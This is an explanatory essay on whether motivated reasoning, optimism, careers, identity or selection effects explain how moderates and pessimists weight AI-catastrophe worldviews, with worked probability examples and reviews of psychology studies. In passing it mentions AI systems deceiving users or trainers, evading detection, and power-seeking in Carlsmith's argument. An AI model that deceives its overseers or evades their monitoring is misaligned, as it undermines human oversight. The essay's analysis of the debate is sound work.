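# Charges of motivated reasoning in how AI risk worldviews are weighted

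## What the two charges say and why the weights matter

Even people who have studied the risks of advanced AI for years disagree widely about how likely it is to end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) reports that Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, puts the chance that AI extinguishes humanity at between one in five and one in three. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of catastrophe at about 5% in 2022 and 10% a year later. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism, puts it above 90%. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Seth Herd, who left neuroscience in 2022 to work on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals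 their makers intend), compares Carlsmith and Soares because both have thought carefully about how to reason well and still reach very different estimates.

When argument fails to close a gap like that, some people explain it by the other side's psychology. Those who expect catastrophe suspect those who do not of wishful thinking, protecting their careers, or avoiding a possibility they cannot bear. Those who do not expect catastrophe suspect the other side of defending an identity, a public record or a dramatic conclusion.

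### Worldviews and their weights

A *worldview*, or model, is a connected set of assumptions about how AI development works, which yields its own probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith's has six steps that must all happen for disaster to occur: someone builds advanced AI, people give it dangerous amounts of power, its goals turn out wrong, nobody corrects them, the system seeks power, and the result is an existential catastrophe. Soares instead lists three things that must all go right to avoid catastrophe: the state of the world allows a good use of AI, researchers solve the technical alignment problem, and the organisations in charge use the technology well. Much of the resulting probability comes from how the model is structured. With invented numbers, six steps at 60% each multiply to about a 5% chance of disaster, while three conditions at 45% each leave about a 9% chance of escaping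 it.

A *benign model* is a worldview on which advanced AI probably does not end in catastrophe. A person can draw on several worldviews by giving each a *weight*, the probability that it is right, and using those weights to average their estimates of the risk. A *moderate* here means someone who takes AI catastrophe seriously but gives benign models substantial weight. A *pessimist* gives them little weight and so thinks catastrophe is very likely. Pinker is neither, because he doubts the extinction scenarios altogether.

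Suppose there are only two worldviews, a benign one that gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and a pessimistic one that gives 98%. A moderate who puts 30% on the benign model gets

0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 98% ≈ 72%.

A pessimist who puts 3% on it gets

0.03 × 10% + 0.97 × 98% ≈ 95%.

The two agree about what each worldview implies and differ only in the weights they assign, which separates their estimates by about 24 percentage points. Disagreements about the details of each model matter less here. If the moderate accepted a 20% risk even under the benign model, the total would rise only from 72% to 75%.

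| Weight on the benign model | Overall chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| 3% | 95% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 30% | 72% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 75% | 32% |
| 90% | 19% |

On this scale, Alexander's range corresponds to a weight of roughly 74% to 89% on the benign model, and Soares's figure corresponds to a weight below about 9%. Neither has described his estimate this way, and the two models fit the published estimates only loosely, because no mixture of them gives Carlsmith's original 5%, which is lower than the benign model's figure.

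A 72% risk leaves a 28% chance of a good outcome, nearly six times the 5% chance left by a 95% risk, though both risks may sound alarming. Someone with a 28% chance therefore has much more to lose from a desperate measure that might backfire than someone with a 5% chance.

In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio points out that humanity has no experience with machines more capable than itself, and so no statistics on what is safe. How much weight to give each worldview is therefore a judgement, and each side suspects that motivated reasoning has influenced the other's.

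### The charges at full strength

Pessimists first object that the weight moderates give the benign model is convenient. A researcher at an AI company who gave it 3% would have trouble explaining, first of all to themselves, why they still work there. At 30%, the same researcher can take the danger seriously, talk about it in public, do safety research and keep the job. Pessimists suspect that wanting to keep the job led the researcher to the higher number. Hope and distress push the same way. Many people entered the field because they love technology and expect AI to cure diseases, and a benign model lets them keep looking forward to that. It also spares them the misery of believing that their own children face near-certain catastrophe.

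Bengio, whose work helped found modern AI, has described two of these motives from personal experience. The 2023 essay says that facing the idea of having contributed to something destructive is painful, and that people tend to find comfort in reassuring arguments instead. Bengio is blunter in a letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), writing "I fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" and admitting to having believed whatever allowed the work to continue. This is good evidence that the motives exist and can influence a first-rate scientist, but weaker evidence about moderates, because Bengio is describing years of treating the danger as remote, and a moderate already gives it a large probability.

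Pessimists can be accused of motivated reasoning even though nobody wants to die, because a person can dread an event and still have a stake in predicting it. These stakes, according to Herd, include attachment to a theory, membership of a group, and an identity as someone farsighted or willing to "look doom in the face". Lowering an estimate of doom from 95% to 60% would threaten that identity, even though it would be good news about the world. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes people who begin with mild warnings, receive attention and praise, and grow more alarmist, then keep going because they want to stay consistent with their earlier statements. The last motive is drama, since a near-certain apocalypse makes a better story than a mixed forecast and gives the person telling it a larger role.

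Ng offers this as a personal observation, without data, and names nobody who followed the path. The charge is still stronger than the common complaint that pessimists enjoy being gloomy, because it describes a sequence of events that someone could check against a person's published statements.

### What counts as motivated reasoning

Both charges use the term "motivated reasoning" from psychology. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the starting point for most later work, Kunda (1990) argued that people are more likely to reach conclusions they want to reach, but only to the extent that they can construct seemingly reasonable justifications for them. Kunda defined the motive broadly, as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". The outcome here is the conclusion, so the objection that nobody wants to die does not answer the charge against the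 pessimists. A wish to have been right about extinction is a wish about a conclusion, and it fits the definition as well as a moderate's wish for good news does.

Kunda also distinguished the wish to reach a particular conclusion, a *directional* goal, from the wish to be accurate. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in their review *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, treat the two as separate influences that can both be strong in the same person. They use "motivated reasoning" in its usual narrow sense, in which the directional goal is strong and outweighs the wish for accuracy. So although most people on both sides plainly care about the truth, saying so is no defence against the charge.

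Motivated reasoning is largely unconscious. In Kunda's example, a person who wants to believe they will do well academically recalls more of their successes than their failures and finds the case convincing. They do not notice that they could have built the opposite case from the same memory, and they keep what psychologists call an illusion of objectivity. Bias can enter at several points, from choosing evidence to judging its quality.

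Several other things can produce the same weights and the same suspicion.

**Strategic talk.** Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that AI insiders who warn of extinction are advertising the importance of their own work and its need for investment. Ng's letter similarly lists companies that want regulation to burden their competitors, founders who want investors, and people who want to sell help with compliance. These accusations are about what people say. An executive who puts the risk at 20% but announces 60% to raise money has reasoned well but misled the public, whereas someone engaged in motivated reasoning believes the number they announce. A gap between public and private statements would be evidence of strategic talk, but a self-deceived person would show no such gap.

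**Confirmation bias** means favouring what one already believes, and it doesn't require wanting the belief to be true. In the experiment that made it famous, published by Peter Wason in 1960, participants had to discover the rule behind number triplets such as 2, 4, 6 by proposing triplets of their own. Some mostly proposed triplets that fitted their first guess. Hahn and Harris (2014) note in *What Does It Mean to be Biased* that participants didn't need to want their guess to be right, and that most found the rule in the end. Someone whose first serious reading on AI was a pessimistic book could spend years noticing whatever fits it while hating its conclusion.

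A **selection effect** is a pattern that arises when people who already hold a certain belief join a group, and the group doesn't change anyone's mind. Suppose that, of 100 graduates, half give the benign model 30% and half give it 3%. If 40 of the first half and 5 of the second take jobs at AI companies, 89% of the new employees will be people who give it 30%. An outsider might conclude that salaries had softened their views, even though none of them had changed their mind. In the same way, organisations that campaign against AI could recruit mostly people who give it 3% without changing anyone's view.

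**An honest difference in priors.** A *prior* is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. The *likelihood ratio*, or Bayes factor, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update, the person multiplies their prior odds by this ratio.

For example, Hahn and Harris describe a task that psychologists used in the 1960s. One bag holds 60% red poker chips and 40% blue, and another holds 40% red and 60% blue. The experimenter picks a bag out of sight and draws a chip. Drawing red is 1.5 times as likely from the mostly red bag (60% against 40%), so one red chip multiplies the odds on that bag by 1.5. If the experimenter returns the chip each time and draws three reds in a row, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4.

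Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, watch those draws. Ann starts out thinking the bags are equally likely, which is odds of 1 to 1. Ben has heard that the experimenter rarely uses the mostly red bag, so he starts at 10%, or 1 to 9. After three reds, Ann's probability for the mostly red bag is 77% and Ben's is 27%. They saw the same chips and updated correctly, and neither cares which bag it is. An observer who knew only the final numbers might easily conclude that Ben was refusing to accept the evidence.

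A motive would change how Ann reasoned. Suppose she would win a prize if the bag was the mostly red one, and the draws came out red, red, blue. The correct answer would be 60%, but if she persuaded herself that the blue chip was a fumble and did not count, she would arrive at 69%. A wrong update alone does not prove motivated reasoning, however. Participants in the original experiments had no stake in either bag, yet they typically updated too little, though in the right direction.

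In the earlier arithmetic, the moderate gives the benign model a weight of 30% and the pessimist gives it 3%. Those are odds of 3 to 7 and 3 to 97, which differ by a factor of about 14. Different starting points could explain the whole gap, and so could different readings of the evidence since. Psychologists faced this difficulty in the 1970s, when, as Kunda recounts, critics reinterpreted the existing experiments on self-serving belief as showing the effects of prior beliefs and expectations, with no motive involved.

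### What a charge leaves open

Proving either charge would show how a person came to hold a belief, but the belief could still be true. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the *genetic fallacy*. A chemist with shares in a drug company has a reason to want its new drug to work, and the drug may work anyway. Even if both charges were correct, with moderates soothing themselves and pessimists guarding their reputations, the evidence would support the same weight on the benign model.

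Kunda's account gives a further reason for caution. If people can believe what they want only when they can build a justification for it, others can examine that justification. A proven bias lowers the value of a person's bare word, but it doesn't make their argument any better or worse. *Debunking*, or discounting what someone says by attributing a bias to them, therefore has most force when the listener is relying on the speaker's judgement and cannot check the reasons. Weights on worldviews often rest on judgement that others cannot check, so the charges have some force.

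Ng lists the incentives to spread alarm, then concedes that any specific person's motives are hard to guess and recommends arguing about the substance. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't help someone who has heard the arguments, finds them inconclusive, and wants to know whose judgement to trust.

A charge of motivated reasoning is a claim like any other, so evidence for it has a likelihood ratio. The facts people usually cite should hardly change anyone's mind, because they are about as probable whether the charge is true or false. For example, a moderate may work at an AI company, but so would many people who honestly gave the benign model 30%. Similarly, a pessimist who has published the same warning for fifteen years may have honestly reached that view fifteen years ago and seen nothing since to change it. To support the charge, an observer would need to find something much more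 probable if a motive had set the weight than if it had not.

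## How a motive can change the weight someone gives a worldview

Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion still need a justification that looks reasonable. Their motive therefore changes the weight they give a worldview through the choices they make while building that justification, such as how to frame the question, what to read and when to stop. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Herd traces this to the way brains learn from reward. A correct answer is rewarding, but so is one that is comfortable or that friends share, and the brain mixes these rewards. When a thought might lead someone to admit a mistake and rethink everything that rested on it, they feel a moment of discomfort and move on before examining it properly. A moderate might do this with the thought that their employer is building something lethal, and a pessimist with the thought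 that ten years of warnings rested on an error.

### Choosing a framing

Before weighing any evidence, a person has to decide which outcome needs explaining. In the 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith asked what would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. This argument is *conjunctive*, because disaster requires every one of the six steps described earlier. Multiplying their probabilities gave about 5%, which Carlsmith had raised to more than 10% by May 2022. Nate Soares, also in 2022, asked what would have to go right, and put the chance of ruin above 90%. Soares listed three conditions and argued *disjunctively*, that failing to meet any one of them would be enough for ruin. Both said at the time that their lists greatly simplified what they believed.

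People shy away from extreme probabilities, so their estimate of the chance of disaster can depend on whether they list the steps to disaster or the steps to safety. In principle the choice shouldn't matter, since the two chances must add up to 100%. But suppose someone lists six steps to disaster and cautiously puts 80% on each, given the ones before. The chance of disaster is then 26%. If they instead list six steps to safety and put 80% on each of those, the chance of disaster is 74%. To get 74% from the first list, they would have to put about 95% on every step, which would feel overconfident even if it were right.

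The first list makes the benign model the default and puts the burden of proof on the pessimistic one, and the second does the reverse. A motivated moderate can therefore pick the first list, and a motivated pessimist the second, without altering any numbers.

How often this happens is unknown. Herd looked for framing experiments close to this situation and found none good enough to use. The belief could also shape the framing, because someone who already believes that safety would take a lot of luck will naturally list the pieces of luck. Herd doesn't think Carlsmith or Soares is stuck in one framing, and reports being able to make the two agree, though only with deliberate effort.

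### Selecting and judging arguments

There is much better evidence on what people choose to read. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants. In a typical study, people stated an opinion or made a decision, then chose from a list of article titles or abstracts, half supporting their position and half not. They preferred the supporting material by 0.36 standard deviations, a moderate effect by the standards of psychology. Hart and colleagues convert this into an odds ratio of 1.92, or almost two to one. Dolores Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

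The preference varied a lot around the average. It was about twice as strong on issues tied to people's values (0.51) as on other issues (0.24). It was also stronger among people with little confidence in their view (0.45) than among the confident (0.23), which suggests that some unconfident people were avoiding articles they feared they could not answer. In studies that compared levels of commitment, the preference was 0.43 among people who were highly committed to their view, for instance because they had justified it to an audience, and 0.15 among the least committed.

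In the case of AI, a motivated moderate reads a paper reporting that researchers caught a model deceiving its users, but skips an essay arguing that the method they used to catch it will fail on smarter models. A motivated pessimist does the opposite.

Hart and colleagues also found that the preference reversed, to −0.39, when the opposing material was more useful for the task at hand, such as preparing for a debate. That result rests on only 11 of their 300 groups of participants, but it matters here because people who argue about AI for a living need to know the other side's case. A pessimist preparing for a debate will read the best moderate they can find. They may still be reading only to find flaws, and Hart and colleagues measured which material people chose, not what they believed afterwards.

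For that reason the next stage, judging an argument once you encounter it, probably matters more among experts. The most detailed evidence comes from *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006), which reports two experiments on gun control and affirmative action, with 126 and 136 students from introductory politics courses. Each student rated the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against it from 0 to 100. Taber and Lodge took the arguments from real interest groups and edited them to similar length and complexity. They told the students to set their feelings aside, to be as objective as possible, and to expect to explain the controversy to others.

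Students with strong views, and those who did best on a 17-question test of political knowledge, still rated the arguments on their own side as stronger. Students with weak views or little knowledge showed little or no bias. A hidden timer showed that students with strong views or high scores spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. Written comments from the second group of students showed that they used this extra time to argue back. They commented more on opposing arguments than on ones they agreed with, and almost all of their comments on opposing arguments were attacks.

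In the same sessions, the students could also open 8 of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled with the group it came from. The most knowledgeable students chose arguments from their own side 70–75% of the time. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control, for example, opened on average six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

Taber and Lodge then measured attitudes again. Among the most knowledgeable students who had rated the balanced set on affirmative action, views had become about 27% more extreme, in whichever direction they already leaned. Views moved apart among the students who had judged the arguments most lopsidedly, but not among those who had judged them evenly. If the same thing happens with AI, a moderate and a pessimist could read the same debate and disagree more afterwards. This is the least secure of the findings, though,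 because earlier attempts to observe such polarisation directly had mostly failed, as Taber and Lodge note.

There is stronger evidence that people rate arguments more highly when those arguments support their own views. In *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, Ditto and colleagues (2018) pooled experiments on partisan bias and found an average correlation of 0.245 between people's politics and their judgements. The correlation was similar for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). Herd translates a correlation of about that size into ratings 8–16% higher for friendly arguments, for example 4 instead of 3.5 on a seven-point scale.

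A moderate whose motives affect their judgement checks every premise of an argument for doom but accepts a hopeful analogy with aviation safety without checking it. A pessimist with the same fault examines the analogy closely but accepts a thought experiment about a superintelligent optimiser without asking whether anyone is building one.

None of this has to be irrational. Someone who has thought hard about a subject for years has reason to trust their own view over a stranger's pamphlet, as Taber and Lodge concede. They do consider it irrational to avoid the other side's information, or to grow more extreme after seeing a balanced mix of information. Only experiments that separate a wish from an earlier belief can settle which of them produces the harsher scrutiny.

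### Remembering, stopping and trusting

Selective memory seems to have a smaller effect. Hart and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis which found that people remember agreeable information better, by 0.23 standard deviations, and they add that flaws in the older experiments had inflated that figure. Herd found results ranging from about 10% better memory for friendly arguments to no difference, and sometimes better memory for opposing ones. People remember what annoys them, and the most annoying opposing argument is often a bad one. A pessimist may remember the person who said we could just unplug the AI, and forget the careful case that AI systems will improve slowly enough for people to correct mistakes. A moderate may remember a failed prediction of doom by a certain date better than the arguments that didn't depend on a date.

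A motive can also affect when someone stops inquiring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has written about *motivated stopping*, which means ending an inquiry once it has reached a welcome answer, and about its counterpart, continuing only because the answer so far is unwelcome. Herd suspects that this is a major factor on complex topics, because every step of the reasoning can be sound.

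By affecting when people stop reading, a motive can change how many of them favour a worldview without changing the average weight they give it. Suppose 100 people start at even odds on the benign model and read arguments that each correctly double or halve those odds. If everyone reads two arguments, about 28 people end at 80%, 44 return to 50% and 28 end at 20%. If they all want the benign model to be true, and read a second argument only when the first goes against it, 50 stop at 67%, 22 return to 50% and 28 end at 20%. The average weight is still 50%, but the number of people leaning towards the benign model has risen from 28 to 50. If they all wanted the benign model to be false and followed the equivalent rule, 50 would lean towards catastrophe.

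So among people who update correctly, stopping early changes how many lean each way but not the average weight. It does more harm in a debate where every argument has a reply. A moderate reads that AI systems may learn to deceive their trainers, reads on to the reply that researchers may be able to detect it, and stops there. A pessimist stops one reply later, at the objection that detection may fail when it matters most. Both treat the last argument they read as settling the question. Herd adds that people later remember the conclusion better than the reasoning, so they are unlikely to notice where they stopped.

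Nobody can check everything, so people base much of the weight they give a worldview on what others think. Relying on experts is sensible, but people also have to decide who the experts are, and they tend to find those who agree with them more perceptive. For example, a moderate finds a measured researcher at an AI company credible and thinks a pessimist's favourite essayist is a crank. The pessimist thinks the essayist is more insightful than anyone else and that the company has bought the researcher. Each then adopts their chosen expert's framing and reading list along with the conclusion.

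Deference also leads to double counting. Suppose a respected thinker's opinion should multiply the odds on a worldview by 3. Three independent opinions would multiply the odds by 27, raising a belief from 50% to 96%. If the second and third thinkers were only repeating the first, the belief should rise only to 75%. Herd suggests that people state separately what they think on their own evidence and what they think after taking others into account, and observes that few do.

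### Herd's estimate of the total

Each of these biases is modest on its own. Herd argues that they compound, because each stage supplies the material for the next, and tries to put a number on the result. The estimate expresses each bias as a Bayes factor, as if it were a piece of evidence that doesn't exist. For someone who takes care to read both sides but is attached to a preferred framing and pays little attention to their motives, Herd uses 1.25 for framing, 1.1 for selecting arguments, 1.12 for judging them and 1.1 for remembering them:

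1.25 × 1.1 × 1.12 × 1.1 ≈ 1.69.

Herd counts the same four factors again for the influence of trusted people, which gives 1.69 × 1.69 ≈ 2.87. The model does not include stopping or double counting.

The biases won't always push the same way, so Herd reduces the total using a guessed correlation of 0.7. Herd describes this as multiplying the total by 0.7, which would give 2.0. The published figure of 2.3 comes from applying the 0.7 only to the part above 1, where 1 means no bias:

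1 + 0.7 × (2.87 − 1) ≈ 2.3.

This version makes more sense, because multiplying the whole total by 0.7 would turn no bias into a bias in the opposite direction.

If a fair reading of the evidence would leave someone at even odds on a worldview, a factor of 2.3 in its favor raises their probability to 2.3 ÷ 3.3, or about 70%, and the same factor against it lowers their probability to 1 ÷ 3.3, or about 30%. Herd does this calculation for four kinds of thinker.

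| Kind of thinker | Factor after the reduction | An even-odds belief becomes | With the bias reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very careful about bias | 1.39 | 58% | 42% |
| Careful only in choosing evidence | 2.3 | 70% | 30% |
| Typical participant in a study | 6.6 | 87% | 13% |
| Highly motivated, in an echo chamber | 44.7 | 98% | 2% |

In the two-worldview example from earlier, suppose the evidence supports a 50% weight on the benign model, and so a 54% chance of catastrophe. Suppose also that a moderate and a pessimist have both read widely and neither is lying, but each is biased. If bias raises the moderate's weight on the benign model to 70%, the moderate will put the chance of catastrophe at 36%. If bias lowers the pessimist's weight to 30%, the pessimist will put the chance of catastrophe at 72%.

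Even so, a factor of 2.3 would not account for the whole gap between the moderate who gives the benign model 30% and the pessimist who gives it 3%. Their odds differ by a factor of about 14. If bias shifted two people's odds by a factor of 2.3 in opposite directions, they would differ by a factor of about 5. Two of Herd's typical study participants would differ by a factor of about 44, which is more than enough to explain the gap. So whether bias could explain the disagreement depends on which row describes the people involved, and nobody has measured that.

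The inputs are weak as well. Herd calls the framing factor a "pure wild guess" and invites readers to substitute their own. Removing both framing factors lowers the 70% to 61%. The social factors are also guesses, which assume that trusted people add about as much bias as one's own mind does. Removing these too lowers the figure to 56%. The factor for judging arguments, 1.12, has the most research behind it, and alone it raises a 50% belief to 53%.

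Even that research studied people and questions very different from those in the AI debate. University students made up 84% of the groups that Hart and colleagues analysed, and the questions ranged from politics (24%) to smoking, hiring decisions and what to buy. Taber and Lodge's students had strong feelings about gun control, but they had not spent a decade on it, as many people in the AI debate have on their subject. Such experience could reduce the bias, since experts have met the best opposing arguments, or increase it, if the pattern among Taber and Lodge's most knowledgeable students holds for experts. Herd reads the wider literature as showing that knowledge usually has neither effect.

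It is also hard to turn a measured preference into a Bayes factor. Herd uses a factor of 1.9 for the typical participant's selection of evidence, taken from the odds ratio of 1.92. (The 70% figure doesn't depend on it, because that row uses 1.1.) But reading twice as many friendly articles does not double the odds. Suppose someone reads eight articles for their side and four against. If each article should multiply the odds by 1.1, the four extra articles multiply them by about 1.5. If each should multiply them by 1.5, the total is about 5. If all eight friendly articles make the same point, the extra four should have almost no effect, and a reader who remembers choosing the list can allow for the selection. The factor of 1.12 has a similar flaw and could be too low, because someone who overrates every friendly argument by 12% repeats the error with each one. Over ten arguments, that compounds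 to a factor of about 3.1.

The estimate also covers confirmation bias in general. Herd thinks a good part of it comes from motives, but some comes from prior beliefs and ordinary habits of attention, so only part of the estimate supports a charge of motivated reasoning. Herd asks readers to treat the numbers as little better than order-of-magnitude guesses, which is about as much precision as they support. They make it plausible that a careful person's weight could be off by 20 percentage points without their noticing, but they don't show whether a particular person's weight is off, or in which direction.

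### Which arguments get written

The discussion so far takes the supply of arguments as given. Even an unbiased reader could give a worldview a skewed weight, because people's beliefs affect how much reason they have to write, and so which arguments there are to read.

Someone who concludes that AI may kill everyone has a strong reason to change careers, raise money and spend years answering objections. Someone who finds the same material unconvincing has a reason to go back to other work, such as fighting malaria. Suppose that, of 1,000 well-informed people, 200 think catastrophe is likely and 800 do not. If one in ten of the first group and one in 200 of the second write seriously about the question, a newcomer will find 20 authors who expect catastrophe and 4 who don't. The literature then leans five to one towards expecting catastrophe, although well-informed people lean four to one the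 other way and every author is sincere.

The four are also an unrepresentative sample. Their conclusion gives them little reason to write, so they usually have another motive, such as dislike of the people who worry about AI, a political quarrel, money, or the fun of mocking a strange idea. This makes their work more likely to be hostile or careless than that of full-time researchers who have a reply ready for every objection. A newcomer who sides with the better-argued work may be learning mostly which side had a reason to spend time on its arguments.

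The side with more motivation to argue can still be right. The scientists who warned that certain industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer were far more motivated than the people who were unconcerned, and the scientists were correct. The imbalance in motivation also may not last. Fossil fuel companies had billions at stake in the climate change debate and funded efforts to cast doubt on the science, so the side with less natural reason to argue became well organised. AI companies have the same incentive whenever regulation threatens their revenue.

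Moderates and pessimists differ less in their motive to write, because a 72% chance of catastrophe is nearly as good a reason as a 95% chance. Both groups mostly write about the danger and how to reduce it. Few people make a career of working out the benign model in detail, saying which problems would turn out to be easy, in what order, and what we should expect to see along the way. A reader deciding whether the benign model deserves 30% or 3% is therefore comparing a rough account of it with a detailed account of the danger. A pessimist can reply that the benign model is undeveloped because there is little to be said for it. But a lack of motive to develop it would also leave the literature this thin, so the thinness is weak evidence for a low weight.

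## The charge against moderates: optimism, careers and discomfort

Hope, a salary and the wish to stop feeling afraid could each push a moderate towards the benign model. Pessimists often treat these motives as one, but the evidence for them differs a great deal. The charge is older than the dispute between moderates and pessimists. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) argued that people dismissed the danger because of optimism bias, conflicts of interest and threatened self-worth. That explanation, like Bengio's confession, applies less well to moderates, because they already take the danger seriously.

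### Optimism

On this version of the charge, moderates accept good news about AI at face value and discount bad news. Suppose a moderate gives the benign model a weight of 15%, then adds five percentage points whenever researchers report catching a deceptive AI system and subtracts two whenever they report that a newer system evaded detection. After five reports of each kind, the weight is 30%, although the reports should have cancelled out. The moderate could still truthfully say that they had adjusted the weight in both directions.

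Psychologists call this *optimistic belief updating*. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) describes and defends the usual experiment. Participants estimate their own chance of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as illness or robbery, then see how common each one is and estimate again. On average, figures that are better than they feared change their estimates more than figures that are worse.

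Part of that asymmetry may come from how researchers score the answers. Shah and colleagues (2016), a team that included Hahn and Harris, argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that perfectly unbiased people can produce it. For example, someone might believe that 40% of people get robbed, but that living on a quiet street halves their own odds. Odds of 2 to 3 become 1 to 3, so they put their own risk at 25%. They then learn that the true figure is 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. Halving those odds gives 3 to 14, or about 18%, so they correctly lower their estimate by 7 points. Researchers using the usual scoring method would compare the 30% with the person's original 25%, count it as bad news, and conclude that the person ignored it.

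Shah and colleagues found no evidence of optimistic updating across five experiments. For pleasant events, such as receiving a present, people even appeared pessimistic.

Garrett and Sharot replied that this pessimism was an artefact. Most of the events on the critics' lists had low true frequencies, so first guesses had more room to be too high than too low, and guesses that are far too high lead to big downward revisions. Lowering an estimate is a response to good news if the event is a robbery, but to bad news if it is a present. They simulated 1,000 experiments for each list, with participants who guessed at random. The critics' lists produced a false bias every time, while lists centred on 50% produced one in about 5% of cases, the rate expected by chance.

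They also reanalysed data from 32 of their earlier participants, working out how a perfect reasoner with the same beliefs would have responded. People fell further short of that standard when the news was bad. In a new experiment on everyday events in the coming month, they found the bias for both pleasant and unpleasant events.

Burton and colleagues reported in 2022 that the asymmetry also appears for neutral events, where nobody has anything to hope for. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (2023) reported that this result did not replicate. Other researchers looked for optimism that only wishful thinking could explain. In four of the studies in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017), participants did not rate their own risk of a misfortune lower than another person's. A modest wishful bias may exist, but the experts on it still disagree about whether anyone has measured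 it.

*How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014), which defends the bias, found it when people estimated their own risks. When people estimated how common a risk was in the population, their prior beliefs accounted for the asymmetry in how they updated. A smoker can believe that lung cancer is common and still expect to escape it, but no one can make that exception for extinction, because everyone's risk is the same.

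The economist Thaler (2022), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, tested whether people lean towards believing that the world is going well for others. More than 1,500 participants answered questions such as what share of children with a certain leukaemia survive for at least five years. For each question, they gave a figure that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and they had to judge how likely it was that the source was the one that was always right. Since they had just called higher and lower equally likely, the direction of the message gave them no evidence about the source, so anyone who trusted "higher" more than "lower" had some other reason.

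Participants rated good news 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. The same method did detect other motives. Participants rated news 5.3 points higher when it favoured their political party, and 8.5 points higher when it said they had performed better than expected. In a follow-up survey, 69% of respondents thought that believing good things about the world makes people happier, so the null result probably doesn't mean that such beliefs are unrewarding.

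This counts against the simplest form of the charge, that moderates expect a good future because believing in one is pleasant. It doesn't help them against the other forms, because party loyalty and self-image did drive motivated reasoning. A future with advanced AI also affects more than strangers. Thaler leaves open that a stake in one's own well-being can drive motivated reasoning, and a moderate with young children has such a stake.

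Moderates can reply that their hope rests on a track record. The AI safety researcher Kulveit (2025) notes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that the last few centuries have taught people that technology generally brings prosperity, and that rule has mostly worked. Someone who applies it to AI starts with a high prior on the benign model, whether or not they want it to be true. A pessimist will object that no earlier technology could outthink its makers. That objection is about which past cases resemble AI, and it would be the same whether or not anyone had feelings about the answer.

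### Careers

Yampolskiy writes that an AI developer who admits the product is unsafe stands to lose such things as reputation, funding and stock options. He cites Upton Sinclair's remark that people struggle to understand something when their salary depends on not understanding it, and draws a comparison to tobacco and oil companies.

A moderate on a company's safety team has incentives in both directions. The job would be hard to justify if doom were nearly certain, as the first section noted, but the company would not need the team if AI were harmless. The most comfortable belief for its members is that the danger is serious and that work like theirs can probably deal with it, which is roughly what many moderates think. This weakens the common reply that safety researchers have every reason to exaggerate the danger because their jobs depend on it, since their jobs depend equally on the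 danger being manageable.

Some critics inside the field extend the charge from individuals to AI safety as a whole. They estimate that more than half of the field's talent works at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. They argue that the labs' incentives therefore bias the field's shared view of how hard alignment is and how well the work is going. Researchers without a lab salary would pick up the same bias by deferring to colleagues who have one. For example, if the evidence supports a 30% weight on the benign model and a lab job doubles the odds people give it, lab staff will put it at 46%. An independent researcher who averages that figure with their own 30% will end up at 38%.

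These critics suspect that the world might be better off if several existing fields each studied the problem on their own terms. They expect such fields to reason worse about AI, but think one group of employers would find it harder to capture them all. They also suggest giving AI safety something like journals or courts, so that people could notice when the mood was shifting and decide whether it should. The claim about talent is an impression that no published count supports. No one has shown that the mood at the labs shifted because of incentives rather than because of what their researchers found.

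Medicine has better data on how funding relates to conclusions. A 2017 Cochrane review pooled 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funder. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results 27% more often than other studies and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often. Flaws in method that standard checks detect did not explain the difference. But a company can make its drug look better by testing it against a weak competitor or leaving an unfavourable trial unpublished, and neither requires self-deception. Companies may also choose to fund the drugs most likely to work.

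An experiment described by the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein avoids these problems because it assigned people's interests at random. Participants played either the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, with up to $100,000 at stake. Everyone read the same case file and privately predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. When participants knew their role before reading, plaintiffs' predictions exceeded defendants' by about $18,500, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their role only after reading, the gap fell to about $7,000, and only 6% failed to settle.

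So a stake acquired minutes ago can change how someone reads a file, and most of the bias arises while they are reading. If the same is true of AI researchers, one who took a lab job and then studied the arguments about catastrophe is more exposed to this bias than one who studied them for years before applying. The second researcher is not immune, since new evidence keeps arriving after they are hired. Unlike the participants, though, researchers would have colleagues to talk to and years to correct a mistake.

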